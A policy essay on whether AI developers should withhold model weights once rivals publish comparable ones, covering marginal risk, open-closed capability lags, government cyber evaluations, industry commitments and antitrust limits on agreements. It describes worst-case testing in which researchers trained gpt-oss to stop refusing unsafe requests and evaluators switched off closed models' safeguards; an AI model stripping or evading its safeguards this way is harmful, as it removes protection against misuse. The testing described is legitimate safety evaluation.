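Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max even though Kimi K3.1 Pro was already public, so a rival's release does not always make secrecy worthless. Alibaba may have expected to earn more from hosted access, since customers also pay for reliability, support and connections to other services. A large cloud company can sell these even when a competitor's model is free.

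Meta published Muse Spark Open but kept the stronger Muse Wonder closed. According to Kitson, Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Developers can thus cite rivals' secrecy as a reason to publish, just as they can cite rivals' releases, but neither was enough to make Meta open its best model.

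OpenAI had behaved similarly in 2025, when it published gpt-oss and withheld its leading models. Companies that follow a rival's release often release a model weaker than their best, because they lose less business that way. This slows a cascade, but the delay may be short. On Amazon's main private coding test, Ergo scored 65.4%, while the previous generation of closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 55.3% and 40.8%. If those older models had been above a capability threshold for coding, keeping them closed would have delayed public access by no more than a generation.

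Concern about danger can also spread. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected American organisations access to Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China might reason the same way once its open models approached that level. Chinese developers continued to publish model weights after that, but Moonshot reduced the hacking skills of K3.1 Pro, which suggests that at least one of them had begun to consider the danger.

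### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Several companies include a justification for following a rival in their safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards a dangerous model requires. These provisions cover both hosted models and published weights.

OpenAI added a clause about this to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to confirm first that the risk had really changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain stricter than the other developer's.

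The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went further by also covering a rival that was only about to cross a threshold. In that case Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", since its own contribution to the risk would be small. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and urge the American government to regulate. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with one that separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

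Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It argued that some precautions lose much of their value unless all relevant developers adopt them, which implies that safety is limited by the least careful developer. It also said that its own adoption of such precautions might depend on whether other developers adopt them.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, had a similar effect because it defined its highest level of risk as applying to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Once another developer had published a model that enabled the same attack, Meta's model would no longer meet that definition. Meta judged Muse Spark Open under a later document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Companies often revise such frameworks, so the wording in force in December 2026 may differ from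 these versions.

Provisions like these are reasonable when a decision is considered alone, because a company that kept strict safeguards after a comparable model became public would lose customers for almost no benefit. OpenAI's promise to announce any change also lets outsiders challenge its reasoning.

When several companies reserve the right to loosen their rules in response to a competitor's release, one careless release can lead all of them to do so. Small increases in danger can also accumulate. If each of ten successive releases is 5% more dangerous than the best model already available, every developer can say that it added little, yet the last model is 63% more dangerous than the best model available before the first release. Measuring every model against the same fixed baseline would prevent this.

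Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer that cites a rival's release to justify its own needs stronger evidence that the two models are comparable than it would if it were only relaxing the filters on a hosted model.

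## What withholding still achieves once a comparable model is public

A developer that cites a rival's release to justify its own relies on the broader argument that withholding a model is futile once people can download a similar one. The argument has four steps.

1. People can already download a model with the same dangerous ability, and nobody can take it back.
2. Anyone who would misuse the new model could do the same with the existing one, just as easily and cheaply.
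3. Publishing the new model would therefore add no harm.
4. Withholding it would bring no other benefit.

If each step of the argument holds, as it does for many models, a developer that withholds its weights gives up the benefits of publishing and protects nobody. The argument weakens when the public model is only roughly comparable, or when defenders could use the time before an equally capable one appears.

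Few people dispute that published weights can't be recalled, but some think governments could still make them harder to get. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that an American ban on a published model would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy replies that criminals also need somewhere to download the weights and hardware to run them, and that American law can reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, though he accepts that it can't easily reach foreign ones. If governments did restrict a dangerous model this way, each release of a comparable model would give them another one to restrict.

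### Marginal risk

Whether a second release adds harm is a question about marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues put this idea at the centre of the debate about open weights in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked how much risk open models add compared with closed models, older technology such as web search, or some other reference point.

Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then gives evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and states all uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough to show an increase in risk, but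 not that the studies were wrong.

Using this method, Kapoor and colleagues reached different conclusions for different kinds of misuse. In early 2024, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models let people without special skills make these images, often on an ordinary laptop, and the images had already harmed victims.

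A frightening answer from a model is therefore not enough to establish marginal risk. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, told an open Chinese model without guardrails that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. Judging the marginal risk would require comparing that answer with what a web search provides and finding out whether lack of information is what stops people from making the virus.

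The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an American government agency, adopted the idea in a July 2024 report on open weights. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- Open weights make the risk greater than it would be if developers kept the same kind of model closed.
- The risk is greater than that from other technology, such as search engines or much smaller models.
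- Future releases would add to the risk from weights that are already public.

The last condition resembles the futility argument, but NTIA (2024) rejected that argument's conclusion. It wanted to avoid stricter rules for open models than for other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits, but added that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. It was also concerned that by the time researchers have enough evidence to justify a restriction, it may be too late to apply one, because most evidence about dangerous abilities comes from models that developers have already released. NTIA nonetheless recommended that the government monitor open models without restricting them for now.

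Analysts still have to choose what to compare a model with. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) asks whether the baseline should include today's AI systems and, if so, whether a company may count its own. It also recommends measuring the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes the strictest testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, but notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with any baseline.

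### How much harm a delay avoids

A simple formula combines marginal risk with time:

harm avoided = extra harm per year from the release × years until someone else publishes an equal model

Suppose criminals cause ten serious incidents a year with existing models and other tools, and a new release would raise this to twelve. If a rival will publish an equal model in six months anyway, withholding prevents the two extra incidents a year for only half a year, which avoids 2 × 0.5 = 1 incident. The other ten a year would happen in any case. If an equal model is already public, withholding delays nothing and so avoids no harm, which is the conclusion of the futility argument.

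The wait for such a model depends on how many other developers could publish one. If each has a constant 30% chance of doing so in any year, the average wait is about 2.8 years divided by the number of developers.

| Other developers able to publish an equal model | Average wait | Incidents avoided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.8 years | 5.6 |
| 2 | 1.4 years | 2.8 |
| 4 | 8 months | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3 months | 0.6 |

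A developer therefore achieves more by withholding its weights when few others are likely to publish. An agreement that commits eight of ten potential publishers not to publish makes withholding five times as valuable for a developer that is still deciding.

The same calculation applies to the benefits of a release. If hospitals and small companies could get an equally capable open model from a rival in six months, they lose six months of use when a developer withholds its own. A short wait shrinks the harm and the benefit in the same proportion, so it can't turn a harmful release into a beneficial one. But it does change the decision of a developer who gains privately from publishing, because the attention that comes with being first doesn't shrink in the same way.

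The extra harm per year is the hardest number to estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) converts companies' thresholds for cyberattack abilities into extra expected harm per year and compares different ways of releasing a model. But all its inputs, including the number of attacks and their chance of success, are the researchers' illustrative guesses.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

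The research organisation Epoch AI regularly estimates how long open models take to match the best closed ones. Its *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber ability at six to seven months in October 2026. The best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the leading closed models had in the spring.

In its most recent estimate, from May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best models in general ability by four months, up from three the previous October. The average gap was 8 points on its index, which combines many benchmarks. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Comparisons between individual models are less certain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2, but their margins of error overlap.

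A six-month lag between the best closed and open models means a developer withholding a new leading model can expect a comparable open model in about half a year. If its model is a year old, a comparable one is probably public already. But the lag exists partly because the leading developers withhold their weights, and it would disappear if they published their best models.

Public benchmarks may make open models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) suspected something like this with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had very strong scores but seemed brittle. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with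 Moonshot.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cyber ability of open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It gave each model 70 tasks, ranging from exercises for technical people with little security experience to problems for experts. It then matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar results and compared their release dates. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to five months behind on these tasks. In a longer simulated attack, GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind and V4-Pro did worse. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months in 2025. Its tests differ from Epoch AI's, so the October estimate of six to seven months doesn't mean that the gap had widened again.

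### The assessment of Kimi K3

A model can come close to the best models in general ability while lagging far behind them in a dangerous one. Clark reports that Kimi K3 typically matched or slightly trailed the best closed models of July 2026 on the benchmarks that developers usually publish. That month, before Moonshot released the weights, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking skills.

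UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two tests. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Chrome, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The second simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

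| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 or 7 of 10 attempts |

K3 was a clear advance over other open models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best. In the network attack, GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 on average. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

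The developer of a leading closed model therefore couldn't have used K3 to argue that publishing its own model's weights would add nothing. The two institutes acknowledge that the evidence is limited, since they ran only a small selection of tests and the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They switched off the closed models' external safeguards, which is the right comparison for a decision about weights because a downloaded copy would not have those safeguards.

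The gap may not have lasted long. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, published two months after K3, solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 in Moonshot's in-house hacking test. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. A claim that two models are comparable therefore needs to specify a date and an ability.

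General scores can also understate the danger. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, resembled a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability but one from February 2026 in cyber ability, so its general score understated its hacking ability by two months.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI used marginal risk to support the release of gpt-oss in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether attackers could train the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. In biology, "High" means the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

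*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers made the model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker who couldn't train such a model from scratch but had skilled staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it rarely refused. For biology, they then trained it, with access to a web browser, on specialist questions and on finding errors in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

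OpenAI researchers compared an altered version of gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below High capability. In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. In cybersecurity, extra training barely helped, and neither model completed any simulated network attack without hints.

The comparison with open models was less clear-cut. Wallace and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, and found that on most biology tests at least one of them matched or came close to gpt-oss as OpenAI released it, without web browsing. The altered version of gpt-oss, which could browse the web, was generally the most capable of the open models. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it scored about three to five points higher than a version of R1 that could also browse. Wallace and colleagues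 concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability.

The researchers didn't give the rival models the same harmful training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them. This strengthens the case for release. But some margins of error were several points wide, and most of the tests substituted harmless tasks for dangerous ones. The tests also didn't measure how easy each model was to adapt and run, which could matter to an attacker as much as its score.

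A closed model such as o3 is an imperfect baseline for an open release because, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, a company can quickly withdraw a closed model but not an open one. But Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, because users often get round their safeguards. OpenAI allowed for this in the biology tests by using a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what a determined attacker might get out of a closed model.

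OpenAI's first question protects against a weakness in the second, because if gpt-oss had reached High capability, similar open models would not have changed that answer. But OpenAI's definition of High refers to a significant increase in "existing risk vectors for severe harm", so the threshold could rise as existing risks grow.

### What withholding can still achieve

Withholding can still have some benefits when a roughly comparable model is public. The clearest is keeping a particular skill scarce, such as the hacking abilities that K3 lacked in July 2026. A developer could publish a version without that skill and withhold the full one, much as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. This works only if users can't easily restore the missing skill.

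Withholding can also keep misuse expensive. In AISI's simulated network attack, a full-length attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. Suppose a public model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, as K3 did. An attacker who can afford ten attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If a new model is no more skilled but costs half as much to run, the same budget buys 20 attempts and the chance rises to 88%. Wallace and colleagues note that repeated attempts are less practical against live systems, where defenders may notice them. Hardware is another expense, and Webster points out that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity. Many more people could run a smaller model with the same skills.

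**Withholding gives defenders time**, which is the benefit AISI emphasises. While a skill exists only in closed models, their developers can give security teams access first. The benefit depends on how the teams use that time. Suppose a release causes two extra incidents a year, as in the earlier example, plus a burst of five in the first weeks because nobody is prepared. If defenders waste the six months before a rival publishes, withholding avoids only one incident, because the burst still happens. If they use the time to fix the flaws that would have caused the burst, withholding avoids six.

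Once a comparable model is public, withholding another no longer provides this opportunity for the skills the public model already has, and may even hinder defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos, who studies AI risk management, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different defenders, since a technology company with its own security staff can use a new model immediately, while a hospital may have to wait for its suppliers.

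Withholding may also set a precedent. Connor Leahy held back his copy of GPT-2 in 2019 mainly for this reason, although he didn't think the model was dangerous. The first developer to publish a model can expect to share the blame if others always follow, but not if they hold back. However, a precedent influences only developers that care what others do, and withholding deprives users of the model's benefits. A developer could set a precedent with less loss to users by waiting a few weeks for outsiders to check that its model is no more dangerous than those already public.

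### The rising baseline

Even if the futility argument is correct about every release in a series, the releases together can greatly increase risk. If misuse starts at ten incidents a year and five developers each publish a model that raises it by 10% from its previous level, it reaches about 16 incidents a year.

| Release | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the original level | Incidents per year |
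| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 10% | 10% | 11.0 |
| Second | 10% | 21% | 12.1 |
| Third | 10% | 33% | 13.3 |
| Fourth | 10% | 46% | 14.6 |
| Fifth | 10% | 61% | 16.1 |

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares such a build-up to a frog not noticing that the water is slowly heating up. It recommends that companies or regulators first decide how much risk is tolerable and then measure marginal risk against that fixed level. Wallace and colleagues similarly warn in their study of gpt-oss that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level without a clear jump at any single release.

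*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify releasing a model partly by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models. The paper also scored every company below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate in terms outsiders could check. Without such a statement, nobody can tell when a series of small increases in risk has gone too far.

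The baseline can rise before anyone publishes a model if companies count the models they expect from competitors. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company may then behave recklessly because it assumes the others will. For example, five developers could each publish a model that none of them would have been willing to publish first.

Other industries often treat the existing level of risk as a maximum. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that new safety practices for AI may undermine established ones. European railways, for example, use a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. Repeating this comparison therefore doesn't increase the risk, but when AI developers allow themselves a small increase at each comparison, the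 increases add up.

A fixed baseline prevents this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the risk in situations such as a ransomware attack on a small company if criminals made no significant use of AI. It then estimates how much AI adds. If developers measured all five releases against such a baseline, the fifth would count as a 61% increase.

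But a fixed baseline can also block harmless releases. Suppose regulators had set a limit of 13 incidents a year, and the third, fourth and fifth developers ignored it. A sixth developer has a model no more useful to criminals than the fifth developer's, but better at translating medical documents. Blocking it would prevent no incidents and would deprive hospitals of a useful tool. Defences also improve, as the *International AI Safety Report* points out, so an ability that was dangerous when regulators set the limit may later do little harm.

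The two approaches can work together. Developers could use a fixed limit to decide whether a new level of danger should become public. If somebody breaks the limit, other developers could match the most dangerous public model but not exceed it. In the example, misuse would then stay at 13.3 incidents a year after the third release, instead of rising to 16.1, and the sixth developer could publish a model no more dangerous than the third. Developers would still need accurate tests. If a test can't distinguish a model that is 3% more dangerous from an equal one, ten successive releases could each pass as a match and together raise the risk by 34%.

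## Agreements among companies to withhold weights

The simplest way to set a common limit on open releases would be for developers to agree on one. By December 2026, AI companies had made three broad sets of promises about dangerous models: the Seoul commitments of May 2024, a Chinese set from December 2024, and an information-sharing agreement from March 2025. None of the published terms includes a joint limit on releasing weights.

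### What companies have promised

Sixteen companies accepted the Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at an AI summit. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. Each company also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its threshold.

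That last promise could cover open weights, since publishing a model is one way of deploying it. A company that took the promise literally would offer only hosted access to a model it could not make safe for download. But each company chooses its own threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it, and may change its approach if it publicly explains why. The text mentions weights only in a provision on protecting unreleased ones from theft, and it sets no penalty for breaking a promise.

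Four more companies joined in February 2025, including Nvidia and the Chinese developer MiniMax (MLex, 2025). By December, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR. Nine of the twelve described conditions under which they would stop a deployment. Mistral, Z.ai and MiniMax, which all publish weights, were among the eight without a framework.

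The Chinese commitments came from an industry alliance guided by a government ministry. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists seventeen initial signatories. They promised to appoint someone responsible for safety, test models before releasing or updating them, and "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". The last promise addresses open releases more directly than the Seoul text does, but each company decides which measures are appropriate, and the commitments include no promise to withhold a model.

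Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show support for AI. Singer also notes that an earlier pledge from the same alliance helped shape Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The Chinese promises might therefore become law more easily than the Seoul ones.

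The third agreement is among members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit. The Forum had six member companies in June 2026, according to its director's testimony to a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three kinds of information that members may share: flaws in models or their safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Sharing is voluntary, and the information stays among the members. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had used the agreement.

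A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell how the Forum would enforce it. The agreement could contain a private clause about releases, but nothing the Forum has published suggests one.

The table shows which of the eleven developers listed earlier had joined each arrangement. For the Chinese commitments, it covers only the initial signatories.

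| Developer | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments | Frontier Model Forum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | No |
| MiniMax | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | No |
| Alibaba | No | Yes | No |
| Moonshot AI | No | No | No |

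Moonshot, which published the strongest open models of 2026, appears in none of the three lists. Of the three, only the Forum has a channel for warning other developers about a dangerous ability, and it has no Chinese or European members.

### The open-weights letter of July 2026

In July 2026, many of these companies jointly opposed restricting open weights. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, the Trump administration considered banning Chinese open models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published the joint letter, whose 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face.

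Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported that the letter had 235 signatories, including Amazon, by 2 August. Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign.

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) accepts that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its signatories still oppose restrictions, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, that outside researchers can find faults in an open model that they could not find in a closed one, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They ask for protections against "real and demonstrated harms" and defend distillation as a normal training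 method.

In a statement from Anthropic on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals or hostile governments. He instead asked for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He added that the testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement.

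Amodei also rejected the assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. This is a good objection for biology, but the signatories have a better case in cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it within days.

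Both sides had commercial reasons for their positions. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Nvidia gains from every new model that needs its chips. Closed developers gain when governments scrutinize open competitors more closely. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including the White House adviser David Sacks warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. That article appeared on 22 July, days before OpenAI signed the letter.

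Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argues that Anthropic opposes a ban in name while seeking to restrict what makes open models useful. Masnick regards distillation as learning from another model's answers, not theft, and expects restrictions to leave developers around the world building on non-American tools. Other critics found it awkward for Anthropic to complain about copying after paying $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

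The signatories and Amodei agreed that most open models should stay available, but disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof before a release. Restrictions that must wait for demonstrated harm will come too late for a model that nobody can recall. Requiring every capable model to pass a test first could block useful releases if the test is badly designed, and established companies might influence its design.

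Signing the letter did not oblige anyone to publish weights. OpenAI and Google signed it and continued to withhold their leading models. Because the letter was about government restrictions, a company could also support it and agree to withhold a model above a narrow threshold.

### The parts of a working agreement

Developers that wanted an agreement to withhold weights would first need a common threshold for which models it covers. In biology, OpenAI's 2025 framework measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. A rival's release changes neither baseline, but it could take a model out of the highest category in Meta's 2025 framework. If each of the three companies promised to withhold models above its own threshold, they might treat the same model differently.

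An agreement should include every developer that could soon reach the threshold, not only those that already have. Signing is easier before anyone has a model that reaches it, because nobody has to give up a finished product and no developer knows who will be first. A narrow threshold also helps, since fewer developers are likely to reach it and each gives up less.

The obligation to withhold also needs a trigger, such as a failed test on a version of the model trained not to refuse requests. When one member's model failed, the others would learn which ability was involved and test their own models for it before publishing. The members would have to choose the tester in advance, because a developer about to launch a model has a strong incentive to dispute a bad result.

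Breaches of an agreement to withhold weights are easier to prove than breaches of most promises about AI, because anyone can see that a company has published weights, whereas a slowdown in training happens out of sight. But by the time outsiders can test a published model and show that its release broke the agreement, people have already downloaded it. The members would therefore need an inspection before release.

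In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay about slowing AI development, Amodei proposed a suitable arrangement in which outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, as some banking supervisors do. Anthropic committed to this on its own. The same evaluators could check a model before its weights became public, provided that developers in China and France also admitted them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called in Fortune (2026) for pacing that is "predictable, verifiable" across companies rather than decided case by case.

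The penalty for publishing has to outweigh the gain. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains 1 by publishing, whatever its rival does, so a penalty above 1 would make withholding the better choice if it were always collected. If members collected it only half the time, it would have to be above 2. Each member could deposit money with a neutral party and forfeit it if it published, but the sum might be too much for a start-up and trivial for a large company.

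An **exit clause** sets out what members may do when an outsider publishes a comparable model. Members would not accept losing business indefinitely without protecting anyone, and several companies already reserve the right to loosen their rules in that case. To keep one careless release from ending the agreement, the clause could let members match the published model only in the ability concerned, and only after an independent comparison.

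New entrants will eventually appear as training gets cheaper. Members could offer them incentives to join, such as computing power for start-ups that lack enough to provide hosted access. The agreement could also set a review date, since a threshold that only five companies can reach one year may be within reach of twenty a few years later.

### Conditional pledges

No developer wants to be the first to stop releasing weights openly while its rivals continue. A conditional pledge avoids this problem by binding its signatories only once enough others have signed. The U.S. National Popular Vote Interstate Compact uses this method. Its member states have promised to award their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once the members together control a majority of electors.

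Suppose the two developers in the prisoner's dilemma can sign a pledge that takes effect only if both sign. If B refuses, A's signature has no effect. If B signs, A's signature changes the result from both publishing, worth −1 to each, to both withholding, worth 0. A therefore loses nothing by signing. But once the pledge takes effect, each could still gain 1 by breaking it, so it needs a penalty. In an assurance game, the pledge could be enough without a penalty.

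With more developers, someone has to choose how many signatures are enough. The table assumes that each of eleven developers has an independent 90% chance of signing and that each one that doesn't sign has a 30% chance of publishing a dangerous model in a year.

| Signatures required | Chance that the pledge takes effect | Most developers left outside | Chance that at least one of them publishes in a year |
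| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 31% | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 70% | 1 | 30% |
| 9 | 91% | 2 | 51% |
| 8 | 98% | 3 | 66% |

If the pledge requires all eleven signatures, one refusal stops it from taking effect. If it requires only eight, it will almost certainly take effect, but it may leave three developers free to publish. Each developer may also hope that others will supply the eight signatures while it stays out. The pledge could instead name the developers that must sign, starting with those most likely to publish.

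The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after it was ratified by at least eleven parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the substances it controlled. A pledge to withhold weights could similarly take effect only after the developers of the most capable open models had signed it.

Fudan University describes a laboratory's report that favours a conditional pause in AI development. Leading laboratories in several countries would stop together, subject to effective verification, because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. An agreement to withhold weights would restrict them less, since they could continue training.

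### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out a more detailed scheme in *Coordinated Pausing: An Evaluation-Based Coordination Scheme for Frontier AI Developers* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some research and development.
3. The other developers hear of the failure and pause related work.
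4. Researchers study the dangerous ability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they meet agreed safety conditions.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways developers could coordinate a pause. In the mildest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. Developers could also sign an agreement to pause, or they could all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models failed the auditor's tests. The strictest version would legally require testing and pausing.

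For weights, the pause would apply to releases. If Anthropic found that a new model gave novices real help with a pathogen, it would warn the other developers, and Moonshot or Meta would check for the same ability before publishing. This could catch a danger that one developer's tests had missed. The shared auditor seems the most useful version, because it could compare unreleased models without revealing one company's secrets to another.

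The final step is harder for open weights, because better filters would not make a downloaded copy safe. Unless the developer can permanently remove the dangerous ability, or society becomes better at defending against it, there may be no clear point at which to end a pause on publishing. A less careful developer could also learn from a warning that a valuable ability is within reach. Alaga and Schuett themselves identify competition law as a particular obstacle.

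### Competition law

An agreement to withhold weights is an agreement among competitors not to offer a product that customers want. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on such agreements, prohibits those that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, outright. They judge many others by the rule of reason, under which they weigh the harm to competition against any benefits to it. People who lose money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

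Companies cannot defend an agreement to restrict competition by showing that competition would be dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an ethics code that barred engineers from competing on price for projects. The society argued that clients would choose the cheapest engineers, who might design unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this argument without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that the Sherman Act treats competition as beneficial, and that only Congress can make an exception where competition causes harm.

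The Court took a similar view in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). The dentists had agreed to withhold X-rays from insurers, fearing that insurers would use them to deny coverage for necessary treatment. The Court held that the dentists could not justify the agreement by claiming that customers would make bad choices if they got what they asked for. AI developers that agreed to withhold weights because customers might misuse them could face the same objection.

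Companies that agreed to withhold weights would have a stronger antitrust defense if the agreement were narrow. They could point out that they still competed on price, quality and hosted access, and that the limit applied only to models that failed a published safety test on biological weapons. A promise by closed developers never to publish any weights would be much harder to defend. A developer that withholds a model on its own does not violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, which requires an agreement. This gives companies a legal reason to prefer commitments like those made in Seoul, under which each company writes its own framework.

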